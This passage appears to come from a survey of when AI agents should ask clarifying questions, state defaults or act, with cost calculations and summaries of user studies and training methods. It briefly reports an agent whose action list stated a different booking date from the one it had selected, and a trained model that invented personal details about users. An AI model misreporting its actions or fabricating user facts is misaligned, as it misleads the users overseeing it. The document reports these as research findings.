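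This suggests that roughly a quarter of people would have ended up with whichever option was preselected. If none of them looked at the form, *r* would be about 73%, just enough for the Berlin default. The comparison is rough because some of them may have read the form and not minded either way. Those people would lose little from a default, unlike a traveller who lands on the wrong day.

The effect also varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a significant increase, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant decrease. Defaults had stronger effects in consumer decisions than in environmental ones, and when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. A user could easily see an agent's default as both, since the agent knows the user's past trips and presents the booking as already decided. The user may then keep a wrong default even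 after reading it.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) cites the same spread in results and tests whether the time available to decide also helps explain it. Across its four experiments, including one with a nationally representative sample, defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly. When people had longer, the effect was trivial or absent. An agent that waits ten seconds before booking is therefore likely to get more passive agreement than one that leaves the proposal open all afternoon.

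### Whether people check what an agent assumes

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of stated assumptions in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They studied Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser while the user watches or does something else. In their first study, with 12 people, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts produced a wrong answer, although participants could inspect every step.

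The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people used it to look for errors in finished work. They found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the original display, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, these estimates are imprecise, and the participants were reviewing answers to questions rather than stopping a purchase. Still, the study gives no reason to assume that users will catch a wrong assumption just because the agent has written it down.

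People also check less when a mistake seems unimportant or the agent has been right before. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking the system's work at first, then no longer thinking about it once it had proved reliable. In their experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed mistakes that made a test fail, but often missed those that produced no warning, and stayed confident. A ticket for the wrong day produces no warning either. If an agent guesses right for a year, *r* may have fallen well below 68% by the time it guesses wrong.

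The notice stating the default can be wrong. In a travel-planning task in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the agent's list of actions gave the start date as July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. Even a user who read the list carefully would have approved the wrong trip. The agent should therefore take the details in its notice from the booking page, not from its own account of what it did.

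Seeing a proposal can reveal preferences that a question might not. Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) often left preferences unstated, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent doing something they didn't want. Similarly, a traveller who has never thought about seats may realize that they want a window seat when the agent proposes an aisle seat.

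Tests with simulated users can easily make defaults look too good. In the experiments by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues that allowed corrections, the simulated user knew exactly what it meant, compared every answer with that meaning, and corrected any mismatch if it had messages left. This amounts to setting *r* close to 1. In a more realistic test, users would sometimes leave mistakes uncorrected. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) includes simulated users who let an agent's wrong inference stand without comment.

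### Less checking after questions

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found signs, in an experiment with 180 people, that users are less alert to what an agent proposes after it has asked them some questions. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference the user hadn't stated. For the lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the related preference was whether users would install it themselves or have someone else do it.

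Half of the participants received a recommendation of about 200 words straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers. Of the three recommendations each person saw, one was correct and the other two each broke one fixed requirement. For example, a user who chose to install the lock might get an otherwise suitable model that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout.

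| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, all responses | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct responses | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, flawed responses | 39% | 52% |
| Named the error, flawed responses | 38% | 30% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who answered the questions felt better understood, were more satisfied, and asked for fewer changes of preference afterwards. But they also accepted more flawed responses and reported less need to double-check. Their general trust in the assistant was not significantly different, so a survey question about trust would not have revealed these effects.

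Participants who answered questions named 23% of the errors on the topics the questions had covered. They named 37% of the errors on the topic the assistant hadn't asked about, almost the same as the 38% in the group without questions. This suggests that a user who is asked about the day might still be about as likely to notice a wrong seat. The greater danger is a mistake in something related to the answer, such as an evening flight that lands after the last train.

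Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether people checked less because they had answered questions or because the response then fitted their wishes, since the two always occurred together, both between the groups and between topics. The two groups did not differ statistically significantly in how many errors they named (30% against 38%), so the experiment shows more clearly that people accepted flawed responses more often than that they noticed fewer errors. The decisions were also hypothetical, so participants faced no consequences for accepting a flawed response.

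The experiment didn't test defaults. Its participants had to find an error in three paragraphs, and a one-line notice should be easier to check. But a detection rate of 38% would be far too low for the Berlin default, whose expected total would then be 1.71. In 24% of the cases where participants later said they had noticed the specific problem, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged. In the Berlin calculation, *r* therefore has to mean the chance that the user reads the notice, sees the mistake and acts on it.

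### When a default suits

A default works best when the agent's guess is very likely to be right. The table shows how many users would have to act on a notice about the day alone for the default to beat asking a question, assuming the same losses as before.

| Chance that the agent has the day wrong | Reading rate needed to beat a question |
|---|---|
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 30% | 94% |

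The figure for 10% is higher than the earlier 68% because this notice can't also correct the seat. A question isn't worth asking if the chance of a wrong day is below 3%, but a notice is worth reading down to about 0.5%. Stating a default is therefore most useful for details that the user should check quickly but that aren't worth interrupting them to ask about.

The mistake should also be easy to reverse. If the user could change a wrong day later at a total loss of 3 units instead of 20, booking without asking would have an expected loss of 0.8, compared with 1.1 for asking about the day. A notice would lower the expected loss further, even if few people read it.

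An assumption usually gets harder to reverse as other work comes to depend on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents long series of requests, each building on earlier ones. Agents working on top of an uncorrected mistake failed the next request far more often, but once the mistake was repaired, the work was as reliable as if the mistake had never happened. Unnecessary objections did little damage, since about 98% of the repairs that followed a false alarm left the code working. For the Berlin trip, the agent should show the user the flight before booking a hotel to match it, and should make it easy to object even for users who aren't sure.

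The user needs to see the notice of the agent's assumptions, and have time to respond, before the agent does anything irreversible. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists insufficient control among the ways such agents fail, since an agent that keeps working without input gives the user fewer chances to step in before its actions take effect. If the agent has no reason to think the user is looking, it should wait for an answer before paying for anything. The notice should be short, with the most serious assumption first. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends helping users examine how the agent has understood the task before it starts, and warns that showing them more of its activity does not by itself ensure effective oversight.

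For the Berlin booking, the arrival day is too important and too uncertain for a default unless the agent knows that this user reads its messages. A default works well for the seat. The agent can cover both in one message: "Would you like to arrive the evening before or that morning? I'll pick an aisle seat unless you'd prefer a window." If adding "window, please" to the reply takes only 0.1 units, the expected total for a user who reads the whole message is 0.75, compared with 1.1 for asking about the day and guessing the seat silently.

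## Keeping the number of questions small

An agent can spare the user a question by stating a default instead. Finding out anything it still has to ask about takes some minimum number of questions, however they are worded or ordered.

### The fewest questions that could be enough

A question with *m* possible answers yields at most log₂ *m* bits. To identify one interpretation with certainty, the agent has to remove all the entropy of its belief, so the average number of questions is at least

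H(*I*) ÷ log₂ *m*.

Suppose four interpretations, A, B, C and D, have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their entropy is 1.75 bits, so the agent needs at least 1.75 yes/no questions on average. It can match this minimum by asking "Is it A?", then "Is it B?", then "Is it C?", stopping at the first yes. Half the time it finishes after one question, a quarter of the time after two, and otherwise after three, which averages 1.75. Splitting the list into two pairs and then splitting the right pair would always take two questions. The agent could also identify the interpretation with a single question that offers all four as options.

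The minimum isn't always achievable. The belief in the Berlin example has 1.47 bits of entropy, but the best yes/no sequence takes 1.65 questions on average. It starts with "Do you want to arrive the evening before, in an aisle seat?"

The minimum number of questions is lower when each question has many possible answers. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024) notes that in Battleship, "What is the top-left corner of the red ship?" can yield well over one bit. Unreliable answers raise the minimum. If 10% of answers are wrong, a yes/no question yields at most 0.53 bits, so removing 1.75 bits of uncertainty takes at least 3.3 questions on average.

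### Stopping once the action is clear

An agent can often stop asking before it knows exactly what the user meant, because it only needs to know which action is best. Suppose a request could mean A (probability 1/2), B (1/4), or either C or D (1/4 together), and that A and B call for one booking while C and D call for another. Asking "Is it A or B?" settles the booking in one question. "Is it A?" would give more information about the interpretation (1 bit rather than 0.81), but a "no" would leave the booking undecided.

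*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that an agent can ask far too many questions if it ignores which answers would change what it does. In their example, adapted here to a laptop repair, the fault has 100 equally likely causes, and each question asks about one of them. Ninety-nine causes call for the same repair, and the other calls for a new battery. An agent that tries to rule out as many causes as possible has no reason to prefer any question, and may ask about 50 on average before it finds the cause. Asking about the battery first would be enough to choose the right repair.

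The EC² method groups interpretations that have the same best action. It then links every pair of interpretations from different groups and weights each link by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts a link if it rules out at least one of the two interpretations. The agent asks the question it expects to cut the most weight, and stops when no links remain.

With A and B in one group and C and D in the other, the links between the groups have a total weight of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Asking "Is it A or B?" removes all of that weight, whatever the answer. Asking "Is it A?" removes all of it if the answer is yes but only 0.125 if the answer is no, for an average of 0.156. EC² therefore selects "Is it A or B?", the question that settles the booking.

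Sometimes several actions would satisfy the user. Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, allow the groups to overlap, and stop as soon as one action suits every remaining interpretation. If a user would enjoy any horror film, the system doesn't need to identify one particular title. Their method links three or more interpretations at once, because links between pairs are not always enough. Suppose one flight suits interpretations A and B, another suits B and C, and a third suits A and C. Any two interpretations share a flight, but no flight suits all three, so the agent can't stop yet.

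For the Berlin booking, EC² would treat the four tickets as four different actions and ask about both the day and the seat. If the agent counts either seat as acceptable, it can stop asking once it knows the day. Neither method specifies what counts as acceptable, so the agent still has to judge that from the losses.

*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that when answers are unreliable, an agent may not be able to cut every link even if it asks every question. Golovin and colleagues therefore set the more modest goal of stopping when the remaining questions could no longer change the decision.

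### When one question at a time is good enough

EC² uses *greedy selection*, meaning the agent asks the question that scores best now without planning later ones. Finding the shortest plan, or even one guaranteed to be reasonably close to it, is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect to find a fast method that works for every problem.

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives two conditions under which greedy selection is nearly as good as perfect planning. A question's average benefit must never be negative, and it must never grow as the agent collects more answers. The second condition, a form of diminishing returns, is called *adaptive submodularity*. The agent also needs a sound prior, and asking a question must not change the truth it asks about, which might happen when users form their preferences during the conversation.

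If these conditions hold and the agent may ask a fixed number of questions, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the average benefit of the best plan of the same length. To see why, suppose the best plan has five questions. Together they would close the whole gap between the agent's current benefit and that plan's. Because returns diminish, at each step at least one available question must close a fifth or more of the remaining gap on average, and the greedy choice is at least as good. After five questions, at most 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the original gap remains. With longer plans, that share rises towards 1/*e*, or about 37%.

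The same theorem covers agents that ask more questions or choose them less accurately. Ten questions chosen greedily achieve at least 86% of the benefit of the best plan with five. If rough estimates lead the agent to pick questions with as little as half the benefit of the best one available, the guarantee falls from 63% to 39%. Language models estimate these benefits imperfectly, so the lower figure may be more realistic.

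The theory is less settled when the goal is to finish in as few questions as possible. Golovin and colleagues state that EC² needs at most 2 ln(1/*p*) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where *p* is the probability of the least likely interpretation. If *p* is 1/8, the limit is about five times as many, which is a weak guarantee for someone booking a flight. Javdani and colleagues give a similar formula. Both results rely on a theorem by Golovin and Krause, who claim only a weaker bound, based on the square of a logarithm, in a revised version of their paper. The published multipliers may therefore be too low.

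Whether returns diminish depends on the score. They diminish when the score is the weight of the links that EC² cuts or, if answers are reliable, the total probability of the interpretations ruled out. They do not always diminish when the score is the value of information.

### Two questions that are useless apart

Suppose an agent has to order taxis for two colleagues, Ana and Ben. Each will arrive at either the airport or the main station, with even odds and independently of the other. They need one taxi if they arrive at the same place and two if they don't. Ordering the right number is worth 1 and the wrong number 0, so guessing has an expected value of 0.5.

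If the user says Ana will arrive at the airport, Ben could still arrive at either place, and the expected payoff remains 0.5. Knowing only where Ben will arrive is equally useless. Knowing both raises the expected payoff to 1.

| Score | First question | Second question, after the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 0 | 0.5 |
| Information about the best action | 0 bits | 1 bit |
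| Information about the interpretation | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Link weight cut by EC² | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

The top two scores rise after the first answer, which violates diminishing returns. If each question lowers the user's utility by 0.1, asking both leaves the user with 0.8 on average. An agent that scores questions one at a time by VoI asks neither, which leaves the user with 0.5. Boutilier's example of six outcomes in a ring illustrates the same problem.

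The simplest solution is often to draft a better question. "Will Ana and Ben arrive at the same place?" has the full value of 0.5 on its own. If the user can't answer it directly, the agent can score pairs of drafts before giving up, since ten drafts make only 45 pairs.

Golovin and colleagues build a much larger version of the problem, in which the agent must identify which of 1,024 groups is correct. Eleven questions are enough, but ten of them reveal nothing about the group until the agent has the answer to the other one. Greedy selection by VoI, or by information about the group, never starts on these eleven because none of them scores above zero on its own. At best it checks the groups one by one, which takes about 512 questions on average.

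They constructed that case to be difficult, but VoI also did badly in a more natural test. The task was to work out which of four economic theories best described how a simulated, sometimes inconsistent person chose between lotteries. Selecting lotteries by VoI identified the theory less accurately than selecting them at random. Information gain did better than random selection, and a fast approximation of EC² did best. When the details of each theory were also uncertain, information gain did best by a small margin.

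### Looking several questions ahead

An agent can also find useful combinations by *lookahead*, which means simulating the answers to a question and the questions that could follow. Looking two questions ahead is enough for the taxis. If the order depended in the same way on where three people arrived, the agent would have to look three ahead. The work grows quickly. With five draft questions per turn and two possible answers to each, the agent must examine 10 branches to look one question ahead, 100 to look two ahead and 1,000 to look three ahead.

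*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this idea with language models. In this method, a model drafts several questions and sorts the remaining possibilities by whether they would lead to a "yes" or a "no". It does the same for the follow-up questions, up to three steps ahead. It then adds up a version of the information gain along each branch, averages over the branches, and asks the question with the highest expected total. These are the results with GPT-4 when the model had a list of the possibilities.

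| Task | Success, plain prompting | Success, lookahead | Average turns, plain prompting | Average turns, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions, 111 targets | 50.5% | 71.2% | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Medical diagnosis, DX | 91.3% | 97.0% | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medical diagnosis, MedDG | 72.3% | 88.0% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Fixing cars and laptops | 43.7% | 67.3% | 17.1 | 11.8 |

In the guessing game, identifying one of 111 equally likely targets takes at least 6.8 yes/no questions on average. The method averaged 10.8 turns in the games it won, so it still had room to improve.

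The table doesn't show how much the lookahead contributed, because plain prompting also lacked the method's scores and its record of the remaining possibilities. Hu and colleagues report that looking just one step ahead performed strongly and that success rose gradually with more steps. They stopped at three to limit the computation. In most guessing games, a question that splits the targets evenly now is also a good start to a longer plan, so lookahead adds little. It should be more useful for problems like the taxis, which these tests didn't include.

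The method also worked better when it averaged over all the follow-up questions it had drafted than when it assumed it would always ask the best one. That assumption lowered success in the guessing game from 71.2% to 63.7%, perhaps because the follow-up that looks best in a simulation is often one the model has overrated.

### Questions and shots in Battleship

An agent doing real work usually has to divide its effort between asking and acting. The Battleship study by Grand and colleagues measured both in a game where the player could ask up to 15 yes/no questions and fire up to 40 shots at an 8-by-8 board. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, and each computer strategy then played 54 games on the same 18 boards. GPT-5 answered the computer players' questions, and the calculations assumed that 10% of its answers would be wrong.

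The researchers added two calculations to the EIG scoring of draft questions described earlier. The first found the shot most likely to hit, based on a sample of the boards that fitted the answers so far. The second determined whether to ask or shoot. The agent asked only if the estimated chance of a hit after the best question, multiplied by 0.95, was higher than the current chance. If the best shot had a 50% chance of hitting, a question had to raise that to more than 52.6%.

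The targeting score in the table combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, and its maximum is 1.

| Player | Questions | Shots | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 28.3 | 0.615 |
| Calculated shots, no questions | 0 | 28.8 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4o alone | 14.1 | 36.6 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o, calculated questions | 14.3 | 36.4 | 0.471 |
| GPT-4o, calculated shots | 12.0 | 22.4 | 0.727 |
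| GPT-4o, both | 11.6 | 21.1 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4o, both and the ask-or-shoot rule | 15.0 | 20.1 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 alone | 8.0 | 22.8 | 0.716 |

Better questions helped GPT-4o very little until it also used the answers better. Choosing questions by EIG raised the information per question from 0.30 to 0.48 bits but the targeting score by only 0.02. Calculating the shots raised the targeting score by 0.28, even though GPT-4o still chose its own questions. Llama-4-Scout, a weaker model, showed the same pattern. A program that asked nothing and calculated its shots did as well as the average person who asked eight questions. An agent may therefore need fewer questions if it first makes better use of what it already knows.

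GPT-5 asked far fewer questions than GPT-4o and scored much higher, but among the human pairs, those that asked more questions tended to score higher. The number of questions alone is therefore a poor measure of a player's skill.

With the ask-or-shoot rule, GPT-4o used almost all of its 15 questions. It asked 3.4 more questions per game and took one fewer shot than with calculated questions and shots alone. That is a good trade in this game, where there is no penalty for asking questions up to the limit. If answering a question took more than about 30% of the effort of a shot, the extra questions would not be worth asking.

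The timing of questions mattered too. People and GPT-5 asked several questions early but kept some for later, when their shots had revealed more of the board. Llama-4-Scout tended to use up its questions at the start, until the ask-or-shoot rule spread them out. An agent on a long task can likewise save a question until it has seen the search results or files that show what to ask.

### When to stop

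The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of questions. It is easy to explain to users and limits the annoyance, but it doesn't adjust for how vague the request is. A confidence threshold, which stops the agent once one interpretation is probable enough, does adjust for that, but not for how much a mistake would matter. Most of the calculations so far use a third rule, in which the agent stops when no question would help enough to justify the burden of asking it.

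| Rule | What the agent asks about the Berlin flight | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask two questions | Day and seat | 1.2 |
| Stop at 90% confidence in the full interpretation | Day and seat | 1.2 |
| Stop at 90% confidence in the day | Nothing | 2.5 |
| Stop when no question is worth its cost | Day | 1.1 |

With the same 90% threshold, the agent asks two questions or none, depending on what it has to be confident about. It can work out a suitable threshold from the losses. Suppose the agent's best guess about a detail has probability *p*, a wrong guess loses *L* units, and asking a question loses *c* units but gets a reliable answer that settles the detail. The question is worth asking if (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*, so the agent should stop when *p* reaches 1 − *c* ÷ *L*. This threshold is 97% for the day and 40% for the seat. With only two seats to choose from, the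 best guess always has a probability of at least 50%, so the agent should never ask a separate question about the seat.

A single threshold can't suit both details or every user. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the best fixed threshold or number of questions changed with the penalty for asking. But an agent that stops when no single question is worth the penalty may stop too early, because two questions are valuable only together, or continue too long, because it overestimates the value of the answers. Scoring pairs of questions makes stopping too early less likely. To prevent endless questioning, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues combine this stopping rule with a hard limit on the number of questions.

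The user can also end the questioning, and the agent should pay attention to how. "I don't mind" answers the question, because it means the options are equally good to the user. "Just book something" gives the agent permission to use its best guess, and suggests that answering more questions would take the user more effort than the agent had assumed. If the user doesn't reply, the agent learns none of this.

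### One message or several

An agent with several questions can put them all in one message, which interrupts the user only once. It can also ask them one at a time, which lets it use each answer to choose the next question, and sometimes to skip it.

As before, let *f* be the effort of stopping to deal with a message, and let *t* be the effort of answering one question. Suppose the agent needs the answer to one question and will need a second answer with probability *q*, depending on the first. Asking both together takes *f* + 2*t*. Asking in sequence takes *f* + *t* + *q*(*f* + *t*) on average. One message is therefore better when

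*q* > *t* ÷ (*f* + *t*).

If the interruption takes as much effort as the answer, the agent should combine the questions when it is more than 50% likely to need both answers. If the interruption takes four times as much effort, the threshold drops to 20%. The taxi agent needs both answers whatever the first one is, so it should ask about Ana and Ben together. Treating the two questions as one message also solves the scoring problem, because the message has a VoI of 0.5.

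Combining questions can also make a minor one worth asking. If the interruption accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 units for a Berlin question, asking about the seat in the same message as the day lowers the total from 1.1 to 0.8.

The calculation assumes that the user answers every question. In practice, users may answer only the first question in a long message, or answer a long list less carefully. A sensible compromise is for the agent to send the questions it needs answered regardless in one message, and to hold those that depend on an earlier answer until it has that answer. For example, it shouldn't ask which hotel the user prefers until it knows whether they will stay overnight.

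Tests often don't measure the advantages of combining questions. Li and colleagues instruct their simulated user to give only one detail per answer, so an agent that asked for both the year and the type of revenue would get only one of them. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests a prompt that tells the model to ask one concrete question, wait for the reply and then answer. This suits the paper's example, a query about the City-County Building that lacks only the name of the city, but it would be inefficient for planning a trip with five open details.

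Asking all the questions in one message also makes timing more important. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and that badly timed interruptions take effort to recover from. The agent should send its message before it builds much on its assumptions and, if possible, while the user is still at the keyboard.

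### Why a low count is a poor goal

Asking fewer questions is an improvement only if the results stay as good, since an agent could simply ask none. CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5, and its results were as good. InterOPT, by contrast, achieved its highest score with about ten questions per problem.

The count also doesn't measure how much work each question takes. "Please list all your requirements" is one question, but answering it may take longer than clicking through five short ones.

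Cutting the number of turns doesn't always save the user time, because the work can move to another step. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) tested PAWNI, a system that helps people write a prompt before they send it to a language model. Four participants needed an average of 6.25 turns with the model on their own and exactly one with PAWNI's help. The total time was about the same, though, at 44.0 minutes without PAWNI and 46.5 with it. Four people are too few for a reliable comparison of times.

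*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) uses a burden score based on how often questions come, how easy they are to read and whether the agent justifies them. To check the score against human judgement, the researchers selected 60 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair had the same number of questions but clearly different burden scores, and people judged which one seemed more tiring. They also judged whose questions were more burdensome, but the instructions for that judgement named the parts of the score. The judgement of tiredness is the better test because agreement on burden could partly reflect those instructions.

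## Training a model to choose its questions

An agent that drafts fifteen questions and scores each one against fifteen interpretations makes the user wait. Developers can do most of this work in advance by training a model. They have it question simulated users thousands of times, reward the questions that help, and adjust the model until the first question it writes is usually a good one. CLARITI and the CLAIM model were both trained in roughly this way. A model trained this way doesn't need a list of interpretations, an answer model or a calculation to score its questions.

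### Calculating now or training beforehand

The usual reason for training, given by Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, is that calculating expected information gain means averaging over every goal the user might have and every reply they might give, which takes too much computation when both are open-ended. Researchers call training a model in advance *amortized* design, because it spreads one large effort over all later conversations. One of the studies below used about 150,000 simulated conversations for two training runs, and another needed 22 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. But the finished model is quick to use, and the one Kriz and colleagues trained was far faster than BED-LLM.

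Calculating the value of information during the conversation lets an agent adjust when the stakes change. Suppose the Berlin ticket turns out to be changeable, so that a wrong day loses 3 units instead of 20. The agent replaces one number, finds that the day question is now worth only 0.3, and books without asking. A trained agent has learned which questions were useful in its training tasks, so it may keep asking about the day.

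*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) offers a compromise. Its model can answer, give several answers, or ask a question, and a cost coefficient steers that choice. A developer can change the coefficient to make the model ask more or less often without retraining it. But the developer can't use one coefficient to specify that the day now matters less than the seat.

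### Two early methods

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on the game of 20 questions. Given eight possible targets, the model generated a question and answered it for each one, repeating this until a question split the targets evenly. They then paired each evenly splitting question, which provides 1 bit of information, with one that provides less than 0.8 bits. They trained the model on 55,000 such pairs to make the better question more likely and the worse one less likely. For comparison, they trained another version only on games in which every question split the targets evenly.

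| Source of the eight targets | Untrained | Trained on good questions only | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items in familiar categories | 56.7%, 7.1 questions | 46.6%, 4.6 questions | 68.9%, 5.2 questions |
| Everyday things | 51.1%, 7.5 questions | 42.2%, 5.4 questions | 61.1%, 5.2 questions |
| Celebrities | 71.1%, 7.6 questions | 46.7%, 5.5 questions | 72.2%, 5.1 questions |

The percentages are games won, and the question counts cover only those games. Training the model to copy good questions made the games shorter, but the model lost more of them, so training on the contrast with bad questions seems to have mattered. Even the better version was well short of perfect, since three questions that each halve the remaining options are enough to identify one target among eight.

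This reward requires a complete list of targets during training. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a model without such a list. The requests were everyday ones, such as asking for a book recommendation, and a language model played users with invented life stories. GPT-4 saw each user's story and wrote an ideal reply to the request. The model being trained, Mistral 7B, held ten conversations for each pair of request and user, asking up to three questions in each. For each pair, the researchers kept the conversation that most raised the probability of the ideal reply. They trained the model on these conversations and repeated the process. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

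Much of this improvement seems to come from using the answers better. When the original model wrote the replies in both cases, the trained model's conversations led to the better reply at most 57% of the time, and only 50% after a third round. Grand and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o in Battleship.

Andukuri and colleagues also found that two training choices made the model worse. When they trained it only on questions, it lost the ability to reply and kept asking questions. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal replies, it learned to make up personal details, because those replies mentioned facts that the user hadn't revealed in the conversation. Training on the model's own replies avoided both problems.

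### Rewarding the details a model recovers

In an October 2026 study, Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model to ask about a picture before generating it. They began with long descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into 20 to 45 details and wrote a yes/no check for each, such as "Does the caution sign feature a black horse and buggy?" The researchers then hid 1 to 15 of the details, and a model rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. One request mentioned a yellow caution sign, a pole and two birds, but not the horse and buggy, the blue sky or six other details.

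A simulated user held the full description, with instructions to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asked as many questions as there were hidden details, without knowing that number in advance, and then wrote a complete description of the picture. A judge model applied the checks to this description, which gave

reward = hidden details in the final description ÷ all hidden details.

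The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the 32. If the assistant could guess a detail from the request alone, most attempts would include it, so guessing it gave little advantage.

On 78 new requests, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2%. Without asking any questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so the improvement came from the conversation and not from better guesses. When the trained versions could decide for themselves when to stop, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average. Training had always fixed the number of questions, so it had never rewarded a good decision to stop.

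The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might stop answering at any point, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. In a test with equally impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained on patient users.

### What happened with people

Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data. Each of the 76 participants completed six rounds, for a total of 456. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt for it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The system then generated one image. Half of the rounds used the untrained assistant and half used the trained one.

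| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Duration | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Tokens the assistant generated | 5,563 | 2,698 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference text | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |

Another model scored similarity on a scale that goes up to 1, and each gain is relative to the participant's first prompt. Both gains were about twice as large with the trained assistant, and the differences were statistically significant. Nobody asked the participants to rate the images, so it is hard to know how noticeable the differences were.

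People answered fewer questions from the trained assistant, but its questions were about 21 words longer on average and the answers about 17 words longer, after adjusting for the number of questions and the photograph. It more often asked broad questions such as "What specific elements should be included", while the untrained one asked things like "What color are the lanterns?" The rounds may have been shorter partly because people waited less, since the trained assistant generated half as many tokens.

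Participants may have stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough, as the researchers suspect, or because the longer questions were more tiring. The study can't separate these explanations. Participants could also see the photograph throughout, so they always had something definite to describe. Someone with only a vague idea for a picture might struggle with a question about which elements to include.

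### Rewarding replies that point to the right answer

CIGAsk (September 2026) is designed to teach a model when to ask and what to ask. Li and colleagues trained it mainly on questions about financial tables, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. GPT-4o played the user and was given the year the user meant. The reward has three parts.

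The first is the quality of the final answer, measured by how many words it shares with the correct one. The second, *counterfactual information gain*, scores each clarifying question by comparing the conversation with a version that lacks the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it).

A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities. If the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raised the probability of the correct figure from 10% to 50%, the gain would be log 5, or about 1.6 nats. The researchers multiply the gain by 0.3 before adding it to the reward. A request for "more context" would add little to the reward, because the user would probably just restate the question.

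This second part gives no signal when the model never asks a question, so the third part rewards the decision to ask. It relies on training data that labels each query as ambiguous or clear.

| Query | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Asking therefore makes a difference of 0.6 on an ambiguous query but only 0.3 on a clear one, which tilts the model towards asking.

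The next table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 1,952 test queries. An answer score of 1 is perfect.

| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to reason, then ask or answer | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
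| CIGAsk without the bonus for asking | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| CIGAsk without either | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

The improvement over prompting and imitation is large, but how much each part of the reward contributes is less certain because every result comes from a single training run. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the answer score to 0.703, a bigger drop than removing either part of the reward alone.

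CIGAsk's 26% also understates the problem, because only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, about 60% of the conversations in which CIGAsk asked a question began with a clear query. The method did much better in this respect on another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked about 81% of ambiguous queries and 3% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774. The steerable method's reported score on the same model was 0.726, though under different test conditions.

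When Li and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions instead of using the frozen copy, the answer score fell sharply, to 0.607. They argue that the question scores then shift as the model changes, so the same question can earn different rewards at different points in training.

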